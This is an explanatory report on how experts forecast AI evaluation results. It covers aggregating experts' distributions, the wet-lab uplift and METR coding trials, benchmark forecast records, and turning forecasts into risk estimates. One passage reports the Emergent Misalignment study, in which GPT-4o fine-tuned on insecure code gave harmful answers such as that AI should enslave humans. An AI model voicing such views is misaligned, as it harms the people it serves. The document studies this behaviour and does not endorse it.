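When the outcome has no upper limit, extreme answers like those in the AI Impacts survey can also distort quantile averaging. If five experts' medians for a task length are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 500 hours, the average median is 106 hours, more than six times the second-highest answer. With pooling, the expert who said 500 hours contributes only a fifth of the probability, so the combined median stays near the other four experts' medians.

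Errors of this kind dominated Cooke's data. He measured the error in each combination's central estimate as a multiple of the true value. The average error was 3.8 for the medians of pooled distributions and 1,472 for averages of the experts' medians. A few enormous misses caused most of that gap, but pooling still had the smaller error under the geometric mean, which limits the influence of such misses (0.43 against 0.63). *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) reports that experts' errors have such fat tails that averaging more of their estimates may never produce a stable figure. For task length, planners can reduce the problem by averaging on a scale of doublings, or by taking the median of the experts' quantiles instead of the mean.

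### Weighting experts by their performance

Cooke's own solution, the Classical Model, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Hanea and Nane describe it as the best-known method that evaluates experts' performance when combining their answers. It gives each expert two scores based on her answers to the test questions.

Statistical accuracy is the calibration score described in the earlier section on preparing experts. If a well-calibrated expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for ten questions, the expected numbers of answers in the four intervals are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. An expert whose counts are 2, 4, 3 and 1 gets a score of 0.31 from a chi-square test. Another, whose counts are 4, 2, 1 and 3, scores 0.0001, with seven of the ten answers outside his 5% to 95% ranges.

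Informativeness measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are, compared with an even spread over a range that the analyst chooses. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their accuracy and informativeness scores. Suppose the overconfident expert scores 1.5 for informativeness and the other expert scores 0.5. His product is 0.00015 and hers is 0.155, so she gets 99.9% of the weight. His higher informativeness score makes little difference because accuracy scores vary by factors of thousands. Many analysts also exclude experts with accuracy scores below 0.05.

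In Cooke's 49 studies, the weighted distributions were about as informative as the quantile averages but much better calibrated. However, he set the weights and judged the result on the same test questions, which favours performance weighting. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) cites research that avoided this by setting the weights on some questions and checking them on others. Performance weighting still made the combination more informative than equal weighting did, without making it less accurate. The paper also cites a test in which researchers randomly swapped answers between the experts in each study. The swaps changed the experts' performance significantly, so the original differences between experts were not just luck.

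Rongen and colleagues then repeated the comparison with five measures of statistical accuracy. Performance weights did better than equal weights on all but one, a version of the CRPS that the researchers criticise as insensitive to important biases.

The weights can greatly change a safety forecast. If L, M and H received weights of 60%, 40% and zero, the pooled distribution would have a mean of 14% and a standard deviation of 8 points. The chance of a result above 40% would fall from one in six to about one in 400. The lower figure may be correct if H has a record of exaggeration. But ten questions distinguish experts only roughly, and the chi-square approximation isn't very accurate with so few. The method also assumes that the answers to the test questions are independent, so planners should draw the questions from several models and kinds of test. They should also publish the equal-weight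 result next to the weighted one.

### When the spread misleads

LEAP's quantiles cover only the middle half of each expert's distribution. The rest depends on the fitted curve, and variance is especially sensitive to that choice. Forecaster A's quartiles in the earlier example were 10%, 16% and 26%. A beta curve fitted to them has a standard deviation of about 12 points, while extending them to 0% and 100% with straight lines gives about 25 points. If the variance between experts equalled that of the beta curve, switching to straight lines would raise the within-expert share from 50% to 82% with no change in the experts' answers. Straight lines are an extreme choice here, but the example shows that a figure like LEAP's 49% depends partly on which curve the analysts choose. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the tails are less reliable and therefore also report the two ranges that need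 no fitted curve.

Rongen and colleagues took studies in which experts had given five quantiles, removed two, and tested how well curves could recover them from the other three. Neither straight lines nor the flexible metalog curve recovered them well. LEAP could largely avoid this problem by also asking for 5% and 95% quantiles, though this would make its surveys longer.

Errors that experts share are harder to fix because they don't show up in the spread. Suppose every expert on a large panel states a standard deviation of 4 points, but the standard deviation of their actual errors is 10. If the errors are independent, the experts disagree widely, and the pooled standard deviation is about 11 points. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because everyone has read the same papers, their estimates cluster, and the pooled standard deviation is only about 5. The average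 estimate is still typically off by 9.5 points, so the panel looks nearly twice as sure as it should, and adding more experts with the same background wouldn't help.

LEAP's question about work hours may have introduced such an error. The institute told respondents that people were using generative AI in about 2% of work hours, a figure from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the low starting figure pulled everyone's forecasts down, neither the spread of the medians nor the pooled range would show it. To test for this effect, planners can randomly split the panel, give each half a different but defensible baseline, and compare the two halves' forecasts.

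## How well did experts forecast planned safety studies?

The wet-lab trial behind many of the earlier examples is the most detailed case of experts forecasting the results of an AI safety study. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran it in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with almost no instructions and nobody to help. The main outcome was the share who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that can't replicate on its own.

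Active Site told the Forecasting Research Institute about the trial in August 2025. Parry and colleagues then surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The trial was well under way, so the forecasts couldn't influence its design, but the respondents didn't yet know the results.

### Forecasts and results

| | Internet only | AI and internet | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
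| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4 points** | **0.8** |
| 95% interval for the true value | 2.8% to 14.5% | 2.0% to 12.6% | −9.9 to 6.9 points | 0.2 to 2.6 |

The biosecurity experts' median forecast was between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The forecast differences and ratios in the table come from the groups' medians, so they only roughly show the effect that individual respondents expected.

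Because of sampling error, the internet-only group's result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14.5%, so neither the 8% forecast nor the 12% forecast was clearly wrong. The forecasts for the AI group were much worse. If the true rate had been 16%, as the median superforecaster expected, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes only about once in 280 repeats of the study.

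How badly the experts misjudged the effect of AI depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. All three forecast differences in the table are above the interval's upper limit of 6.9 points, but all three forecast ratios are inside the interval for the ratio. The virologists were furthest from both success rates, yet they expected AI to multiply success by only about 1.3. Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all the trial's tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests that the virologists mostly misjudged how often novices would succeed and were less wrong about how much AI would help.

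The trial's designers had been even more optimistic than the median respondent. They chose the sample size on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Their assumptions about individual tasks show where they went wrong:

| Task | Assumed (internet only / AI) | Result (internet only / AI) |
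|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% / 58% | 55% / 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 59% / 86% | 18% / 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% / 63% | 12% / 18% |

An earlier survey could have shown that the trial might miss a real effect. If the true success rates had been 12% and 27%, the medians for the whole panel, the trial would have had roughly a 75% chance of finding a significant difference. With the superforecasters' 8% and 16%, the chance would have been about 45%. The actual rates were even lower, and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore compatible with a moderate benefit. The AI group also did better at most intermediate steps and grew cells successfully about six days earlier on average.

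Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that so few people completed all three tasks that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. It also describes the chance of completing all three as the product of the chances for each task, which would be true if success at one task were unrelated to success at the others. The internet-only group's three rates multiply to about 1%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three tasks, so the same few people must have tended to succeed at each one. If an expert had forecast each task's rate perfectly and then multiplied the rates, the resulting forecast would have been far too low. Planners who split an outcome into parts should therefore also ask how the parts are related, for example what share of the people who succeed at one task will succeed at the next.

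### Were the superforecasters really better?

The superforecasters had the most accurate medians, but the statistical support for differences between the groups is weak. Parry and colleagues used t-tests, which compare averages:

| Comparison | *p*-value, internet-only forecast | *p*-value, AI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists against everyone else | 0.179 | 0.065 |
| Superforecasters against both expert groups | 0.727 | 0.239 |

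None of these p-values is below the usual 0.05 threshold. The 0.727 looks strange because the superforecasters' median was 8% and the experts' was 20%. A few extreme answers can shift an average without affecting the median, so some superforecasters may have given very high numbers.

The researchers also tested how much the ordering depended on which respondents were sampled, by repeatedly redrawing them at random. In more than 75% of the redraws, the superforecasters had the lowest medians for both groups of novices, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues call this ordering robust, which seems generous because the order could have been different in nearly a quarter of the redraws.

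The superforecasters' advantage looks clearer across more questions. Twelve of the survey's questions about the trial had known outcomes, and the researchers ranked respondents by their S-scores on them. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to background, the top 15 would include no virologists only about 1.5% of the time.

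But all twelve questions were about one trial, so they are far from independent. Anyone who overrated novices would have forecast too high on most of them. The researchers also acknowledge that the choice of the top fifth was arbitrary. The virologists probably overrated novices in this trial, but it is much less certain that they would do worse than superforecasters on a different kind of study.

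### Were the experts overconfident?

The respondents' medians were too high. Whether the respondents were also overconfident depends on how wide their ranges were, as with the two imaginary experts who shared a median of 16%.

The survey collected quantiles because the S-score requires them, but Parry and colleagues do not say in their text which quantiles they asked for or how often the results fell inside the respondents' ranges. Readers therefore can't tell whether the typical respondent considered 5.2% unlikely or practically impossible.

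Even the share of respondents whose ranges contained each result would be limited evidence, because all the ranges are for the same trial. Planners would need to see the same pattern in several unrelated trials.

There is better evidence that forecasts of this kind tend to be too high. DellaVigna and Vivalt had results for 66 of the social-science projects in their study and found that forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average. The average forecast was still a fairly good predictor of the actual effect. A planner could therefore use experts' forecasts to judge which of several studies is likely to find the largest effect, while expecting most effects to be smaller than forecast.

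### How the results changed the experts' views

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents completed a second one. By then they had learned the trial's results and seen each other's forecasts. Both surveys asked for the probability that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. "Major" meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

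The median probability fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had forecast the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a related 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, also reports a median expert estimate of 0.3% for annual risk.

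Respondents lowered their forecasts of what novices could do in the laboratory much more than their forecasts of outbreaks. This is reasonable, since laboratory skill is only one factor in outbreak risk, and mid-2025 models are an imperfect guide to 2028 models.

Respondents also estimated what the outbreak risk would be given different results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. A tenfold increase in the success rate would raise the estimated risk only about fourfold.

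Planners can use such answers to check whether each person's beliefs are consistent. Suppose a respondent gives the three risks above, and considers the three results 70%, 20% and 10% likely, with no others possible. Her overall risk should then be

0.7 × 0.3% + 0.2 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 1.3% = 0.48%.

If she had said 0.2%, she would have to change at least one of her answers. The check doesn't work on the published medians, because the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on another.

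The respondents also agreed more closely about outbreak risk in the second survey. In the first, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Parry and colleagues suggest that both the trial's results and the other respondents' forecasts brought the estimates closer together. Agreement is less reassuring when it comes from seeing other people's forecasts than when it comes from laboratory evidence, but the survey doesn't show how much each contributed because everyone received both. The researchers could have tested this by showing a random half of the panel only the results.

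For a repeat in 2026, the median forecast of the AI group's success rate was 7%, and the middle half of respondents ranged from 6% to 7.5%. For 2030, the median was 11% and the middle half ranged from 8% to 15%. These ranges measure disagreement between respondents, not the range of likely results. In a group of 77, five successes is the only possible result between 6% and 7.5%. Even if the true rate were known to be 7%, the chance of exactly five successes would be less than one in five.

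The forecast for 2026 may also be too low. Respondents had just learned that the success rates in 2025 were 5.2% and 6.6%, and their forecasts may have stayed too close to those numbers. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed participants' conversations with the models and found that the mid-2025 models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. It concluded that future trials could find more uplift. The analysis can't show how many more people would have succeeded with better advice, since some would have failed for other reasons.

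### METR's trial of AI coding tools

In a 2025 METR trial, software developers' forecasts of how AI would affect their coding speed were wrong even about the direction. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the developers expected AI to speed them up by 24%, but that tasks took 19% longer with AI.

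METR had also asked outside experts to forecast the trial's result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports that economists expected AI to shorten the tasks by 39% and machine-learning experts expected 38%. In the trial, the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

Even after taking part in the trial, the developers mistakenly believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Each developer completed a task only once, either with or without AI, so they couldn't see how long it would have taken the other way. In the wet-lab trial, however, novices with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Experts' experience of using AI tools may therefore be a poor basis for forecasting a trial, unless they have also measured the tools' effects.

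METR's main comparison gives one central estimate for each group of experts. It shows that the experts were wrong on average, but not how uncertain they were.

Later trials have been harder to interpret. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes a February 2026 update in which METR said AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. But METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, because of who had taken part. Origo's *A programozók már meztelennek érzik magukat az MI nélkül* (2026) reports that many developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most from AI stay away, the trial will probably underestimate its effect. An expert forecasting such a trial has to predict who will take part as well as how much AI helps.

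One way around this is to give everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to make a script for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This speed-up is between two models, so it isn't comparable to the 2025 result, which compared AI with no AI.

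Experts can also underestimate AI. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3 times). It thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

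These expectations were informal, and forecasts of how much AI speeds up research may not have been about exactly the quantity METR estimated, so this case is weaker evidence than either trial. But it is a reason not to lower every forecast of what AI can do just because the wet-lab and coding forecasts were too high.

### The survey about emergent misalignment

Researchers have also used a survey to test whether others could have predicted a model's bad behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans.

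Before releasing the paper, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real results with plausible alternatives. According to Owain Evans, a co-author, respondents found the real results highly surprising.

Mixing alternatives in with the real results was a good precaution against hindsight bias, because respondents couldn't decide that a result had been obvious without knowing which results were real. But ratings of surprise don't correspond to fixed probabilities. One person might call a result "very surprising" if she thought it had a 1% chance, and another might use the same words for 15%. Researchers therefore can't apply a proper scoring rule to these answers or check whether the respondents were well calibrated.

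The wet-lab survey is therefore the only one of the three that clearly collected distributions. The emergent-misalignment survey could have done so too, by describing the training and the test and asking experts for quantiles of the share of the model's answers that would be misaligned. That share was one of the study's main results, at about 20% on a selected set of questions. The forecasts would still have shown only whether researchers could predict the result once someone had suggested the experiment, not whether they would have thought to ask a model trained on insecure code about unrelated topics.

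## How well have experts forecast benchmark scores?

Forecasters have a longer record on benchmarks than on large uplift trials, because evaluators publish new benchmark scores frequently and there have been only a few such trials. The benchmark record begins in 2021, and people who claim that experts underestimate AI usually cite its first results.

### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Participants gave probability distributions for the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which contains problems from contests for strong high-school mathematicians, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other two tested vision.

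| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The actual MATH score was above 20%, which the forecasters had considered extremely unlikely, according to *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 Planned Obsolescence essay. Hypermind's software limited how wide their distributions could be, which may explain the miss on MMLU but hardly the one on MATH.

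A single paper caused the whole MATH surprise. Google's model Minerva scored 50% in a paper published one day before the deadline, and the best published score before that was about 7%. If Steinhardt had set the deadline two days earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters' median was therefore less of a mistake than the low probability they gave to much higher scores. When the outcome is the best published score, one paper can raise it several-fold in a day, so a sensible distribution has to give some probability to a large jump.

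It isn't clear that AI researchers would have done better. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that even the contest's forecast of 52% on MATH for 2025 surprised him, and that he wasn't sure his own range would have included 50%. Planned Obsolescence found no other researchers who had registered predictions in advance.

The next round of forecasts was more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own distributions for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result fell at his 41% quantile and the MMLU result at his 66% quantile, so his median was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd had given similar distributions. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH inside their range but missed MMLU badly for the second year running. Their median for MMLU was 72.5% when Steinhardt published his forecasts, although he thought that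 combining two existing models would give 74.2%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%.

Whether the crowd's forecast for MATH in 2023 was too high or too low depended on the resolution rule. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median of 76.3%, with the middle half of the forecast between 70.7% and 79.5%. The official result was 69.6%, just below that range. The paper that reported this result also included a version of the model that scored about ten points higher, but it didn't count because it was trained on data that the rules excluded. Under a looser rule, the crowd's median would have been a little too low instead of too high.

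### The 2022 tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held the same year, domain experts and superforecasters debated each other's forecasts and then revised them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
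|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are the probabilities of a result at least as good as the real one, both groups underestimated all four outcomes, but only the Olympiad result fell outside a 90% range, and only for the superforecasters. The experts' forecasts for the three benchmarks were modestly too low. The MMLU result, for example, was at their 75th percentile.

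Other published figures make the experts' MATH forecast look worse. Steinhardt reports that their median for 2024 was 80% and their 95% quantile was 95%. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025. That result would be at the very edge of the experts' 90% range, whereas a probability of 21.4% would put it well inside. The discrepancy may arise because the tournament resolved on an earlier or differently defined score, or because the institute combined the experts' answers in another way, but the published figures are not enough to tell which.

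Some of the superforecasters' error came from not knowing the current score. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had reached 50% at about the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts a lot in the later stage. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have looked better at first because they had heard about Minerva. Giving all the forecasters a dossier with the latest scores would have removed this advantage with little effort.

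Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects like energy and weapons, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

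The typical participant did not beat either of two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and another that continued the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend formula.

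### A survey of forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the best scores AI systems would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of the 421 participants. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and they were neither a random sample of experts nor especially senior. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

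Participants could also give an 80% range, and the review reports how many of these ranges contained each result. The review is therefore the most informative public record of how well individuals' stated uncertainty about benchmark scores matched the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
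| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the starting code's performance and 1 is a human expert's. The best scores for the first, second and fourth benchmarks include OpenAI's model o3 or come from after its announcement, which happened while the survey was open.)

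Across the benchmarks, about 81% of the 684 usable ranges contained the result, almost exactly the 80% expected of 80% ranges. Even on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, most people's ranges included the actual score. Some median forecasts were off, but the forecasters were not overconfident overall. They did much better than Hypermind's forecasters in 2022, though this rests on five results from one year, and fewer than 40% of the respondents to each question gave a usable range. People who volunteer a range may be better at judging their uncertainty than those who don't. Epoch revised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing, and the table's share of ranges containing that result may still be based on the lower figure.

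Epoch read the forecasters' written reasons to find out why their Cybench forecasts were too low. Some hadn't continued the existing trend and had argued loosely that the tasks looked hard. Others thought developers would hesitate to publish high scores, because a model that is good at cybersecurity contests might attract unwelcome scrutiny. The question was about the best reported score, so forecasters had to predict what developers would publish as well as what models could do, and this second group was wrong about what developers would publish.

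On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters instead predicted too high a score. They argued that developers train hard for this benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly once they leave the bottom of the scale. Epoch still considers these arguments broadly right. 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model Epoch tested, but no single model came close to solving that many. Epoch suspects the shortfall could be due to chance and doesn't think forecasters should change their views much because of it.

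Luck also contributed to the near-perfect medians. Before o3's announcement, the median for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above. The two errors nearly cancelled out. The starting figure of 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, whereas the final score came from Epoch's, in which o3 had reached only about 19%. On RE-Bench, the evaluators ran Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and testing other strong models might have produced a higher score. Some respondents had forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the seven tasks' theoretical maximums, probably because they hadn't considered that the score had a maximum.

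### Forecasts for 2026

At the end of 2025, LEAP asked its experts to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of harder programming tasks. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed on 20 December.

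The benchmark's makers regularly replace its problems, so later models may score lower on later sets. The forecast question will still resolve at 33% or more, since it asks for the best score. The set behind the 33% score had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the institute's post. When the experts answered, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the score, but it could have added several points. The institute's summary gives only the median expert's central forecast for 2026, so we can tell that this forecast was too low but not whether 33% fell inside the experts' ranges.

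The latest LEAP forecasts of this kind concern METR's 80% time horizon, the length of tasks that an AI model completes with an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of the longest horizon by the end of 2026: 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

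That result was above the public's median but 18 minutes short of the experts' median of 3.4 hours. The experts' median will probably turn out too low, because the question does not resolve until the end of the year, a further rise of 10% would be enough to pass it, and a single model had just doubled the record. However, METR's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol show that people may disagree about which estimates count. As with LiveCodeBench Pro, the institute's summary gives no ranges for this forecast. The same experts' median date for the first model to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028.

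Even forecasters with good records can be too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the AI Digest survey, but her January 2026 forecast of the 50% time horizon for the end of the year already looked clearly too conservative by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She first thought events had refuted this, but on closer inspection found the case ambiguous.

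Another LEAP question, which asked the panel in early 2026 when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, can't be scored yet. ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's own benchmark of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticized the institute's summary of the answers for leaving out the nuance of the full report. The institute has since reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems will probably rank above superforecasters on one type of question. But that report relied partly on preliminary rankings, and reaching parity would not meet the question's requirement that AI beat superforecasters.

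### Do experts systematically underestimate AI?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from Steinhardt's contest that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. It quotes his 2023 post, which describes results in "the far right tail" of the forecasts, but that phrase refers only to Hypermind's forecasts for 2022. Steinhardt's evidence about experts in that round came from conversations. His main finding for the following year was that experts who wrote down real forecasts did fairly well.

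The claim needs a broader test, and the direction of each error is a simple place to start.

| Forecasts | Result above the median | Almost equal | Result below the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, MMLU, videos | | Altered images |
| Tournament, 2022 | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, Olympiad | | |
| Steinhardt himself, 2022 | MMLU | | MATH |
| AI Digest, for 2025 | Cybench, OSWorld | RE-Bench, FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified |
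| LEAP, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro | | |

Forecasts were too low eleven times and too high three times. These results are not independent, because the same advances in language models raised scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, and the same people made all four forecasts in the tournament. If the results were independent and both errors equally likely, a split at least this lopsided towards low forecasts would happen about 3% of the time. Counting each round of forecasts as one result is closer to the truth. Two rounds were mixed, and the other three leaned towards low forecasts, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

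The record is therefore suggestive but far from conclusive, at least if one only counts whether forecasts were too high or too low. The size of the misses is further evidence. Forecasters considered the 2022 MATH result nearly impossible, and correlation between benchmarks doesn't explain that error. But the large misses are partly due to which benchmarks people choose to forecast.

Researchers build benchmarks to be hard for current models. MMLU's makers wanted a test harder than earlier ones, and MATH's makers reported that larger models were improving only very slowly and that real progress would need better algorithms. The best score so far can't fall, so if it is 7%, a forecast of 12.7% could be too high by at most six points but too low by up to 87. This explains why the memorable errors are nearly all underestimates, but not why underestimates are more common, since a well-calibrated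 median forecast would still be too low only half the time.

Whether forecasts turn out too low or too high also depends on the subject. Most of these benchmarks test language, mathematics or programming, where AI has advanced fastest. In a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, experts overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated it in language and programming. For example, they expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python around 2026, and it did so in 2021. In a contest about robots, forecasters might have overestimated progress instead. The only benchmark in Steinhardt's contest that tested robustness, the one with altered images, was also the only one on which the forecasts were too high.

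Forecasters can also underestimate the highest score even if they judge each model correctly. Suppose ten developers will each release a model, and each model's score is normally distributed with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten independent scores will be about 55% on average, so an expert who answers 40% has described a typical model well but is about 15 points too low for the best one. The gap would be smaller for real models because their scores are correlated. This mistake may be one reason forecasts of records tend to be low, and planners can reduce it by asking about a named model or by reminding experts that the question is about the highest score.

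In the wet-lab trial and METR's 2025 trial of coding tools, experts made the opposite error and expected too much of AI. Such trials measure the average participant's performance rather than the best result. Forecasters also tend to be too optimistic about social-science studies, so their optimism about trials may have little to do with AI. Two trials are too few to establish a rule, but they show that experts don't underestimate AI on every measure.

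In the AI Digest survey, experts' forecasts of real-world outcomes were too low in some cases and too high in others. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the result, a smaller share than for any of the benchmarks. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

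Survey respondents who expected machines to surpass all workers by 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, though the difference was well within chance (*p* = 0.39). This result doesn't support recruiting only experts with short timelines to correct for underestimation.

In biology, whether experts appear to have underestimated or overestimated AI depends on what the question measured. Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave a median probability of 30% that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate of how much models can help non-experts. Yet novices in that summer's wet-lab trial got much less help from the models than experts had predicted. Both errors are possible because a developer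 can raise a rating based on tests that involve no novices and no laboratory work, or because it can't rule out the danger.

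## How do these forecasts enter risk estimates and decisions?

A benchmark score or a success rate doesn't measure harm. To get from a result to a risk, planners need two things from each expert. One is a distribution over the evaluation's possible results. The other is a conditional forecast for each result, meaning the probability of harm on the assumption that this result occurs. If result *i* has probability *pᵢ*, and the risk of harm given that result is *rᵢ*, the overall risk is

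Σ *pᵢrᵢ*.

Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that a new model will score high on a virology test. She puts the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.5% if it does and at 0.3% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate of the annual risk is 0.2 × 1.5% + 0.8 × 0.3% = 0.54%.

Planners can check her consistency by also asking her directly for the overall risk. If she says 0.3%, her answers are incoherent, because the high-score case alone contributes 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%, and she would have to believe that an epidemic is impossible if the model scores low. Her answers could pass this check and still be wrong.

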